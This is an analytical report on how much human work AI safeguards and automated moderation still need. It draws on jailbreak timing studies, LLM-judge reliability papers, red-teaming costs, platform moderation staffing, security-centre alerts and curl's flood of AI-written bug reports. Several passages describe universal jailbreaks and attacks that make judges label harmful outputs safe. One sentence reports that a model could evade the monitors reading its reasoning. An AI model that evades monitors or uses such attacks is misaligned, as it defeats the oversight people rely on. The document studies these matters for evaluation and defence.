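Success rates don't show how much effort an attack takes, so the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, records how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The experts broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second.

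*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, the head of the Institute's red team, adds figures for different kinds of request and different developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a more recent figure.

| System and type of request | Expert time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | UK AI Security Institute |
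| System released six months later, biological misuse | over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| One system, biological misuse | about 5 hours | Davies |
| The same system, other harmful requests | about 10 minutes | Davies |
| Recent systems from different developers | 30 minutes to 5 hours | Davies |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in May 2026, hacking tips | about 6 hours | The Star |

Protection against biological misuse clearly improved in some systems, but safeguards remained easy to bypass for other requests. The 2026 figure may mean that strong protection has since spread to hacking, but it doesn't establish a trend because it concerns a different model and possibly a different standard of success. Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". His team has broken every system it has tested. He also notes that developers' papers can make models look hard to break, while social media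 posts make them look easy to break. Both can be accurate if they concern different requests.

Safeguards that take longer to break don't necessarily reduce the human work of defending. The Institute attributes the improvement mainly to developers' effort in building and testing safeguards, so the seven hours partly reflect work that defenders had already done. More capable models were not much harder to break, and in data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Red-teaming a strong safeguard also takes more expert time, about 40 times as much if finding a flaw takes seven hours instead of ten minutes.

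However, fewer attackers will persist for seven hours, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. Developers could therefore have fewer incidents to investigate and fewer repairs to make. But one person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with everyone. The published times cover only attackers' work, so it is unknown whether defenders' total hours rise or fall. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improve, and he expects this to continue where attackers are determined.

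Attackers may also need fewer expert hours in future. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The monitored model can also be an attacker. In September 2026 OpenAI said, based largely on adversarial tests, that GPT-6 Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

### How reliably LLM judges grade attacks

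Large tests produce more outputs than people can read, so testers often use LLM judges to determine which attacks succeeded. A flaw stays hidden if the judge misses a harmful output, and engineers may try to repair a flaw that doesn't exist if it flags a harmless one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers in Germany and Canada, tested judges on outputs produced by attacks. The researchers attacked four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and used one judge to pick out outputs that looked harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these, and four other specialised judges classified them. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Adjusting their thresholds didn't solve the problem. Combining their verdicts didn't either, because the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

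One judge had already labeled every output in the study harmful, so plain refusals, which are easy to grade, were mostly missing. The finding that judges did no better than chance may therefore not hold for attack outputs in general. The paper is also inconsistent about how many outputs people considered harmful. Its counts work out to 22%, but the percentages printed beside them give 78%. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the outputs the first judge labeled harmful were false alarms.

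Such errors can distort a comparison of attacks. An attack that produces thousands of outputs is likely to produce one that a judge mistakes for harmful, even if the model never gives dangerous help. In one comparison, the attack that appeared most successful became the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each harmful request instead of declaring success at the first. To guard against false alarms, Nasr and colleagues checked all of their successful attacks by hand.

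Other studies found better agreement between judges and people. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge matched two safety experts' labels on 86.7% of 270 responses. The paper gives false-negative and false-positive rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, but it appears to have divided both kinds of error by all 270 responses. Its other figures imply that about 195 responses were harmful and 75 harmless, which would mean the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and flagged about 13% of the harmless ones.

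*Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two general-purpose models used as judges with three human annotators. Corrected for chance, agreement between the judges and the annotators was 0.71 out of 1 for the tested models' reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers, at least as high as agreement among the annotators. The sample had only 80 cases, but the result suggests that good general-purpose models may judge more reliably than the specialised ones in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The two studies used different material, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole difference.

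Errors by automated judges can still create a lot of work for human reviewers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a panel of automated judges that had the best balance of errors among those its developers tried. The panel passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs were hazardous, it would flag about 4,250, 80% of them wrongly. Checking every flagged output for 3 minutes would take about 212 hours. The reviewers' verdicts would be uncertain as well, because trained annotators, too, find responses to attacks harder to assess than ordinary ones.

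The benchmark's developers warn against treating their absolute failure rates as precise, but they consider the panel stable enough to compare systems. This assumes that the panel makes similar errors on each system, which two papers give some reason to doubt. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that unfold over several turns, two newly released judges reported attack success rates that differed by about 30% for two of the five models tested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the output. A model could therefore appear safer because the judge is less accurate on that model's style of writing.

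Attackers can also target the judge directly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), in which some attacks made judges classify every harmful output as safe. That study did not include attackers with full knowledge of the defence protecting the judge, so a real attacker with that knowledge might do even better.

### The labour in a repair cycle

A repair cycle needs red-teamers to find attacks, labellers to confirm which ones succeeded and engineers to change the check. Neither Apollo nor Anthropic has said how many people worked on their engagement. If two red-teamers and two engineers had worked full time for the two weeks, they would have spent 320 hours. Labelling 1,000 outputs at 3 minutes each would add 50 hours. The total of 370 hours is close to the 400 hours used for one repair in the staffing arithmetic.

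The 91 reviewers in the worked example read for a combined 546 hours a day, so a repair of this size would take less time than they work in one day. One such repair a week would add about 10% to their hours. On these assumptions, repairs alone are unlikely to cancel the savings from a check that replaced thousands of reviewers, even though specialists cost more per hour. Some exercises are much larger. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, and labelling the outputs for *A Coin Flip for Safety* would have taken about 330 hours at 3 minutes each.

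How often the cycle has to repeat matters more than the cost of one round. Apollo Research expects to repeat its campaigns whenever a developer releases a new version of its monitor or models become riskier. Apollo has a commercial interest in this view, because it sells monitoring software and invites developers to commission such campaigns. But test results do go out of date quickly. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were current on 17 July 2026. When Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had already released a new version of its automated approval, which Anthropic acknowledged could change the outcome.

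### Automated red-teaming

Automated red-teaming can replace some manual red-teaming. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attempts at attack challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most challenges, especially those that rewarded systematic exploration. People sometimes did better when a challenge required creative reasoning.

Nasr and colleagues found a larger advantage for people. On a selected group of defences and scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. But the human figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, so it is weak evidence of how a typical red-teamer would compare with the automated search. Both studies date from 2025, and automated attackers have probably improved since, as the UK AI Security Institute's newer technique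 suggests.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that automated tools save some time but can't tell a team which kinds of failure to test for. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that experts from each field must write the first examples and principles, which developers can then use to build automated tools. If attackers move into a new field, some of this work has to be repeated.

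People also have to confirm what automated red-teaming finds. If 22% of apparent successes were real, as the counts in *A Coin Flip for Safety* imply, people would need to read about 460 flagged outputs to confirm 100 real ones, which would take 23 hours. That is manageable, but an automated tool can produce new candidates much faster than people can read them. Teams can read less by checking a sample to estimate a judge's error rate, but they still need to examine individual attacks closely enough to repair the weaknesses behind them.

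In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue that automation should support red-teamers instead of replacing them. They acknowledge that automation can lower costs, widen testing and reduce exposure to disturbing material. But they warn that focusing on efficiency could repeat the problems of content moderation, where moderators had to work faster without better support and automated tools could add to their workload by flagging harmless posts. They would rather use automation to generate variations of attacks written by experts, or to train newcomers on material that gradually becomes more severe.

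Their essay relies on this parallel and on earlier research with content workers, but it doesn't compare the hours or results of the two approaches. It is more persuasive about harms that depend on local knowledge, such as hate speech that only members of a community would recognise, than about technical weaknesses, where a successful attack is easier to define and automated search already works well.

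Zhang and colleagues also show why this labour is hard to count. Red-teamers include employees, specialists, outsourced contractors, gig workers paid per task, and unpaid volunteers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes their insecure employment and the risks to their mental health, harms that a count of hours leaves out. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), the public knows very little about who does the work.

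## Staffing and error records from content moderation

Content moderation probably provides the largest record of automated checks used against people who adapt to them. Platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and TikTok decide which videos, posts and accounts break their rules. Classifiers remove much of the material on their own, reviewers (usually called moderators) judge part of the rest, and users can appeal removals. Scammers, drug sellers and propagandists rework what a platform has removed and post it again.

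The staffing arithmetic is much the same as for AI systems, because harmful items are rare and a platform can trade missed harm for false alarms. But a platform can restore a wrongly removed post, whereas an agent that has deleted a database has already done the damage. Platforms also get reports from users, while most chatbot conversations are seen by only one person. A drug seller's coded advertisement has to stay intelligible to buyers, so a moderator who knows the local slang can learn to read it, whereas a prompt injection only has to work on a machine. Moderation records also contain no equivalent of a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour.

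### YouTube without its moderators

In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its roughly 10,000 moderators home because of Covid-19. Until then, moderators had reviewed the videos that classifiers flagged, and had cleared millions of them every quarter. With fewer moderators available, YouTube could either remove only the videos they had time to check or let the classifiers remove videos without human review.

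YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company let the classifiers remove videos on their own, knowing that they would remove more harmless ones. It accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. To soften the effect, YouTube issued no strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules.

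| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos restored after appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removals in the table come from Tubefilter (2020), the appeals from MyJoyOnline, and the restored videos from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* (2020). People appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. The restored videos amount to 1.4% of that quarter's removals, but the true share of mistakes was probably higher, since nobody contested the other 97%.

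Each appeal goes to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, and YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals. These appeals still restored little of the human review work. At 10 minutes each, 325,439 appeals would take about 54,000 hours, or roughly 140 people working six hours a day for a quarter. The mistakes were a better reason to bring moderators back than the appeals workload. In September 2020 Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing moderators back. He said that machines could not be as precise as people, and that hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation especially needed human judgement. Tubefilter asked how many moderators had returned but reported no figure.

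This episode is unusually informative because the moderators left for a reason unrelated to the quality of the classifiers. But YouTube made its classifiers stricter at the same time, and people in lockdown may have uploaded different videos, so the effect of losing moderators can't be fully isolated. The classifiers of 2020 were also much weaker than today's language models.

Facebook lost reviewers in the same months and removed less of some kinds of material. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) says that the company relies heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury, and that their work improves the technology that finds near-identical posts. Facebook acted on 1.7 million suicide and self-injury posts in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. However, Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide*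 (2020) notes that the figure had been 5 million at the end of 2019, so most of the fall came too early for missing reviewers to explain it. Facebook's actions against child nudity rose from 8.6 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 9.5 million in the second.

Appeals to Facebook fell sharply that spring because almost nobody could file one, while appeals to YouTube doubled. The number of appeals is therefore a poor measure of the number of mistakes unless users had the same opportunity to appeal throughout.

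### Meta's change to language models

In 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used improved language models to take posts out of the human review queue when it was sure that the posts broke no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. That left moderators with posts more likely to be harmful.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors for moderation (Meta, 2026). Accenture is one of these vendors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said people would still make the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. AI would take on repetitive reviews of graphic material and areas such as drug sales and scams,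 where adversaries keep changing tactics. The survey of security operations centres discussed earlier recommended nearly the opposite, leaving people to recognise new threats.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company would move to "AI-first enforcement" only where the technology had consistently outperformed its existing systems in all of its tests, including comparisons with its most experienced reviewers.

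The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that language models replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta in 2025. Meta aimed to raise this above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives the same figure of about half but doesn't tie it to 2025.

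Automating half of the review requests doesn't necessarily halve the number of reviewers needed, since the remaining items may be harder. But the saving could still be large. If language models settled 90% of the flags in the worked example, and each remaining flag took a person twice as long, 18 reviewers could do the work of 91. The Financial Times reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was its reason and pointed to better quality.

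### How much Meta's test result can support

Meta says that its language models make 13% fewer errors than people when enforcing its rules, and catch 10% more real violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one removal in ten was a mistake. If the 13% reduction applied to those mistakes, about 8.7 removals in every hundred would still be wrong. That is a modest improvement, but it could spare millions of posts. Meta's users produce hundreds of billions of posts and comments a quarter, and the company says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of them, or up to 100 million for every hundred billion.

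Nobody outside Meta has verified the result. Infobae (2026) points out that published accounts don't describe how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included. An average could hide worse performance in languages with few speakers. The result also depends on which reviewers Meta used for comparison, because hurried vendor staff are easier to beat than its most experienced reviewers. Meta was telling staff to replace Google's Gemini model with its own Muse Spark at about this time, but neither The Decoder nor heise online says which of the two achieved the result.

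Soon after the March announcement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urged Meta to publish the results of its testing and red-teaming. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and of sparing people the most disturbing material, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

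In early tests, Meta's systems caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details. This may have prevented a lot of harm, but it didn't replace any reviewers, because no review team had caught these attempts.

Earlier policy changes make any trend in Meta's errors harder to interpret. In January 2025 the company decided to allow more speech and enforce fewer of its rules proactively. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that its enforcement mistakes in the United States then fell by more than 75%. If a company removes three quarters fewer posts with the same accuracy, its wrongful removals will also fall by three quarters. The drop is therefore weak evidence that Meta's AI had improved.

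### Job cuts and employees' warnings

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026) reported that the layoffs began on 20 May 2026. They affected about a tenth of Meta's workforce across the whole company, so the figure is not a count of lost moderation jobs. According to heise online, the first moderators to go were mainly people working for outside firms whose contracts Meta did not renew.

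In November 2026, several Meta employees anonymously described the effects to The Guardian. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, a Romanian account of that report, says that some moderation teams had lost half or even two thirds of their staff. One employee tried to report problems to particular teams and found that they no longer existed. Employees said that the AI misread nuance, especially outside English, and often removed legitimate posts. They also said that its speed spread each mistake further and that users now found it much harder to reach a person who could help.

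One employee said Meta was cutting both low-paid contractors and full-time staff who handled complex cases. The full-time cuts matter more for safety, because in March the company had said it would strengthen its specialised internal team. A few anonymous employees can't establish how common these cuts were, but they were well placed to notice when a team disappeared. Meta replied that its automated tools made fewer mistakes than people in its latest tests, and that users could appeal.

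Employing fewer moderators also exposes fewer people to harm at work. Former contract moderators in Kenya said they had developed post-traumatic stress disorder after reviewing violent images for about $1.50 an hour.

The Guardian also reported a rise in account takedowns recorded by Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. The group documented 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025. Infobae reports that it documented 514 there in the first six months of 2026, nearly five times as many per month. Știrile ProTV gives 657 for the same six months, but Infobae explains that this total covers all platforms.

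The cause is unknown. Some employees blamed the AI, but the count includes only cases that one organisation documented, and more people may have reported cases as the organisation became better known. The count also doesn't show that each takedown was a mistake or that AI made the decision. For example, Meta attributed most of the removals in Brazil to court orders and election rules. Users are known to have appealed in 296 cases. Only 98 of those had a documented response, and it isn't clear whether a person wrote any of the responses.

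### TikTok's European moderators

TikTok has published more useful staffing figures because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report on their moderation. It had already cut moderators in several countries before the latest of these reports. Thubron's *TikTok lays off hundreds of content moderators, replaces them with AI* describes a 2025 plan affecting about 300 people in London, about 150 job losses in Berlin and 500 in Malaysia the year before. TikTok said AI identified and removed over 85% of the content taken down for breaking its rules.

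TikTok may have had reasons other than AI for the London cuts. It was moving work to hubs such as Lisbon and Dublin, and it announced the plan a week before staff were due to vote on joining a union. The union accused the company of union-busting.

| Period | Moderators covering the EU | Items removed | Share removed automatically | Accuracy claimed by TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 6,354 (October) | – | – | 99.12% |
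| First half of 2025 | – | 27.8 million | – | 99.2% |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | 112 million | 93.8% | 97.6% of automated decisions |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 | about 104 million | 94.1% | – |

The staffing figures and the latest removal figures come from Drecksler (2026). The number of moderators for late 2025 follows from his statement that TikTok later added 64. The figures for early 2025 and the accuracy for late 2024 come from TikTok (2025). The rest of the data for late 2025 comes from Social Media Today and Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. A dash means these sources give no comparable figure.

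The number of TikTok moderators fell by 41% in under two years. Nearly all of the decline came before 2026, and then the number rose slightly. That rise is too small to establish that the decline has ended, but it shows that a higher automated share doesn't always mean fewer moderators.

TikTok counted comments for the first time in late 2025, so the rise in removals from 27.8 million to 112 million doesn't show that harm quadrupled. The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable either, because the later one covers only automated decisions, while the earlier ones describe TikTok's moderation systems generally. If 2.4% of the automated removals in late 2025 were wrong, TikTok would have made about 2.5 million mistaken removals in six months.

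Moderators can also have a great deal of work even when most removals are automated. The 5.9% of removals in early 2026 that were not automatic come to about 6.1 million items, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators presumably judge many more items than that, including posts they leave up, appeals and checks on the classifiers, none of which count towards the share of removals. The share also excludes harmful posts that neither the AI nor a person found. If TikTok's classifiers began to miss more harmful posts, and people didn't find them either, the automated share could stay at 94%.

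### Who may decide a complaint

The Digital Services Act limits how far platforms can automate appeals. Under Article 20, a user can complain free of charge for at least six months after a platform removes a post or suspends an account. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

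This rule applies to how platforms decide individual complaints, unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which concerns the design of high-risk systems. It doesn't require a person to make the original decision, so it allows TikTok to remove 94% of violating items automatically. It also sets no minimum time for considering a complaint. A platform would probably satisfy the wording if AI examined the evidence and drafted answers for staff to approve, even if they approved nearly all of them. The experiment with Microsoft's email agent suggests that staff could easily end up doing so.

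The number of complaints makes this a practical problem. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, nearly 50 million. Spending 10 minutes on each contested decision would have required around 10,400 full-time reviewers for the full two years, and spending one minute would have required about 1,040. The rule therefore protects some human jobs, but the number depends on how much attention counts as supervision.

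KPMG compared the independent audits that the Act requires and found that duties related to content moderation received the most negative opinions, especially those on complaint handling.

Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute settlement body. These bodies review far fewer cases, but they often disagree with the platform.

| Who reviewed the decisions | Number contested | Share overturned |
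|---|---|---|
| Platforms in the EU, over two years | 165 million | about 30% |
| Out-of-court bodies, mainly cases about large platforms | over 1,800 | 52% of resolved disputes |
| Appeals Centre Europe, hate speech that platforms had left up | – | 70% |

*EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* reports that from April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified in Ireland, overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions and 58% of YouTube's in disputes over content the platforms had left up. Like the success rate of Anthropic's appeals, these figures are not overall error rates. They do give a rare view of missed harm, because most appeals come from people whose own posts were removed and so expose false positives far more often than misses.

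Platforms' published counts of reversed decisions can also be wrong. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that Google had to revise the number of videos it had restored in the third quarter of 2023 because of bugs in its reporting system. Small changes in these counts between quarters therefore deserve little weight.

### Users who change their language and methods

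Some users replace forbidden words with slang, code words or emoji, and change them again once moderators recognize them. Meta says its new systems can follow these changes in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before. The Oversight Board's co-chairs are less confident about coded language. Meta and the co-chairs could both be right if the models recognize codes that are already common but often miss new ones.

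Human reviewers' decisions are also used to train moderation models. Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions about appeals, according to heise online, and YouTube said in 2020 that human review was necessary for training its classifiers. If companies keep few reviewers, they will have fewer recent decisions to train on when users change their methods. A language model may need far fewer examples than an older classifier, so a small expert team could be enough, but it would have to include people who know the slang of each place. Employees say the AI is weakest at non-English moderation.

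Scammers adapt on a larger scale. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, so users reported up to about 13 million first. Meta also closed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and found that these operations were becoming more sophisticated and industrialised. These totals don't show whether Meta is getting better at stopping scams, because they rise both when it catches a larger share and when scammers post more.

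A drop in users' reports is somewhat better evidence, because users notice what the check has missed. Meta says its new AI cut impersonation reports by over 80% for the most impersonated celebrities. But impersonators might respond by copying less famous people, which the figure would not show.

Checking posts one at a time isn't enough to counter some forms of adaptation. In 2025 Meta disrupted an Iranian influence operation in which some accounts posed as experts, including fake political scientists, and others spread their posts. Finding such a network requires investigators to connect accounts whose individual posts may look ordinary. Meta also sent legal letters to 46 companies that had advertised apps for making fake nude images, after removing over 344,000 such advertisements in three months. Counts of moderators don't include the investigators and lawyers who do this work.

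### Work that leaves the platform

Removing a post automatically can still create work for people outside the platform. When Meta finds sexual exploitation of children, it reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation. Meta sent NCMEC over 2 million reports from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the third quarter of 2025 and over 2.6 million in the fourth. Reports of inappropriate interactions with children, which include cases of adults trying to meet a child and of children in immediate danger, rose from over 486,000 to over 660,000.

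Spending 3 minutes on each of the quarter's 2.6 million reports would take 130,000 hours, or about 330 people working six hours a day. The actual time could be much lower, because software can group copies of the same image, or much higher, because investigating one dangerous adult may take weeks. The increase in reports might reflect more abuse or better detection. Either way, better automated detection can increase the need for people outside the company, and few would want Meta to stop reporting to reduce that need.

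Appeals bodies, volunteer groups such as Repro Uncensored, and users who search for a human contact also do work that isn't counted in a platform's headcount.

### Fewer moderators and an uncertain amount of harm

The evidence that automation has reduced the number of moderators is fairly strong. TikTok's EU staff fell by 41%, and Meta says it intends to use fewer outside vendors, which fits its employees' accounts. Moving jobs between countries and general cost-cutting explain some of this. But neither platform has had to return to its earlier staffing as YouTube began to do in 2020, even though their users have kept adapting. So far, these two cases count against the claim that adversaries always force companies to rehire the people they replaced.

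It is much harder to tell whether users are as safe as before. Meta's most relevant published measure is prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules. The estimate relies on a sample labelled by reviewers, so changes in their work can change the result. On Instagram, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise by roughly half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the increase to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the sample.

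Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. This could make the labels more consistent and the samples larger. But if similar models both remove posts and estimate how many harmful ones remain, both would miss posts that use a new code word the models don't recognize, and measured prevalence would look steady while more harmful posts got through.

People could guard against this by labelling a random sample without seeing the AI's verdicts. If 0.1% of views involve harmful content, estimating that share to within a tenth of its value takes a sample of about 384,000 views. At 3 minutes each, labelling them would occupy about 49 people for three months. Separate estimates for ten languages would require about 490 people. That is far fewer than the 10,000 moderators YouTube once had, but far more than might be on a team kept only for appeals and difficult cases.

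## Workload records from security teams and software maintainers

Security staff and software maintainers work through queues of alerts, vulnerability reports and code changes. Monitoring software raises an alert when activity on an organisation's network looks like an attack. Attackers cause some alerts, and employees doing ordinary work cause the rest. Vulnerability reports come from outsiders who believe they have found a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Code changes come from colleagues and, increasingly, from the AI agents they run.

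A longer review queue is therefore weak evidence that adversaries have adapted, because an outsider using a chatbot or a colleague using a coding agent can double a reviewer's work without trying to get anything harmful past review.

### Alerts in security operations centres

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, surveys security operations centre staff every year. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports that 79% of 444 respondents use AI tools. 36% have made the tools part of a defined workflow, and the other 43% use them informally. These percentages don't measure how many alerts AI closed or how many hours it saved.

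The staffing answers don't suggest that centres have analysts to spare. Respondents named a lack of skilled staff more often than any other challenge, although only 14% chose it. Executives SANS surveyed separately said that hiring freezes and headcount limits were their biggest constraint. Crowley expects demand for generalist analysts with strong AI skills to grow, but he sees no sign of this in hiring yet. SANS sells training, so it has an interest in reporting a skills shortage.

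The answers also depend on who gives them. Among the 69 executives, 59% said management pays close attention to hiring and retention in these centres, compared with 32% in the main survey. Analysts were the most common role among the 444 main respondents in SANS (2026), but there were only 86 of them.

Companies that sell AI for this work publish time savings. According to Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), 72% of teams already using AI say that it cut investigation time by at least a quarter. This figure is self-reported, whereas Microsoft's email trial timed its analysts. The same survey found that 46% of teams that had built their own AI tools later scrapped or replaced them. Prophet Security sells finished tools, so it has a commercial interest in that result.

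Even if the time savings are real, they may not reduce staffing. Prophet Security reports that the median organisation receives roughly 100 alerts a day and that the median thorough investigation takes about 45 minutes. Investigating every alert would take 75 hours a day, or 12 to 13 analysts working six hours each, but 35% of the centres surveyed have fewer than ten. A team of nine could investigate about 72 of the 100 alerts. If AI cut the time per alert by a quarter, the same team could investigate 96, which would still require all nine analysts.

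SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) states that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. It calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to give each one ten minutes. TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which argues for combining AI with human analysts. Many centres never provided that level of review, so counting the difference between 94 analysts and a smaller AI-assisted team as jobs saved would be misleading.

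None of these figures isolates the work that attackers cause by adapting. The number of incidents handled has been the measure centres report most often for ten years running, and 70% of Crowley's respondents use it. He points out that this number could rise because a centre has improved or because its environment has become more dangerous. It can even fall when an attacker learns to stay below the alerting threshold. Finding that attacker requires threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders without waiting for an alert. Hunting is probably where adaptation adds the most human work, but a count of alerts excludes it.

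A security centre's logs of alerts closed without an analyst, compared with its staffing before and after it adopted automated tools, would be better evidence than any of these surveys.

### How careless reports ended curl's bounty

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, has published an unusually detailed account of the second queue. Curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Seven experienced maintainers assess its vulnerability reports, and most of them have other jobs. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. In a little over six years the project received almost 600 reports through the bounty, and assessing one could take from hours to several days.

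By July 2025 the bounty had paid over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, but the quality of reports was falling. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimates that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", machine-written accounts of problems that didn't exist. Only about 5% identified a real vulnerability. The team was receiving about two reports a week, and had recently received eight in one week.

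Each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. With 5% of reports valid, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every genuine vulnerability. Some members had only three hours a week for curl, so one false report could take all of that time.

Stenberg first tried to control who submitted reports and how. According to LWN, a news site covering free software, he made reporters declare on a form whether they had used AI. The form worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting AI use. He also banned reporters who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* describes seven reports that arrived within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but after a good deal of work the team concluded that none was a vulnerability. The project ended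 the bounty at the end of January.

The curl project also moved its reporting channel from HackerOne, a commercial platform for vulnerability reports, to the code-hosting site GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) calls the move a mistake. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March but did not restore the rewards.

### Better reports and more work

The reports had improved by April 2026, when *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of genuine vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at least as high as before AI-written reports became common. Almost every report now involved AI, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

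When a reader asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that it had changed nothing and that the tools had improved. But the project had just stopped paying for reports, which may have put off people hoping for easy money. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend. They are unlikely to have all dropped bounties recently, so better tools probably explain much of the improvement. Money may still matter, because ITPro reports that Google paused its own bounty for open source software over mostly invalid automated submissions.

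Willison quotes Stenberg's account from May 2026, when the team was receiving more than one report a day. If each report still took 1.5–12 hours, the time spent per genuine vulnerability had fallen by about two thirds since July 2025, to 10–80 hours, while the weekly load had risen from 3–24 hours to 10–84 hours. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had raised concerns about it. Better reports may also take longer to assess, since the team can't dismiss them at a glance.

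The curl project responded by limiting the reports it accepted, as Naito recommends for overloaded institutions. Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026* quotes the announcement that curl would handle no vulnerability reports that month, even those sent by email.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the archive of his blog, Stenberg calls this part of a survival strategy. He expects each report to take as much work as before but hopes more people will share it. He also acknowledges that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws before users receive a fix. The change covers most reports, since over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity.

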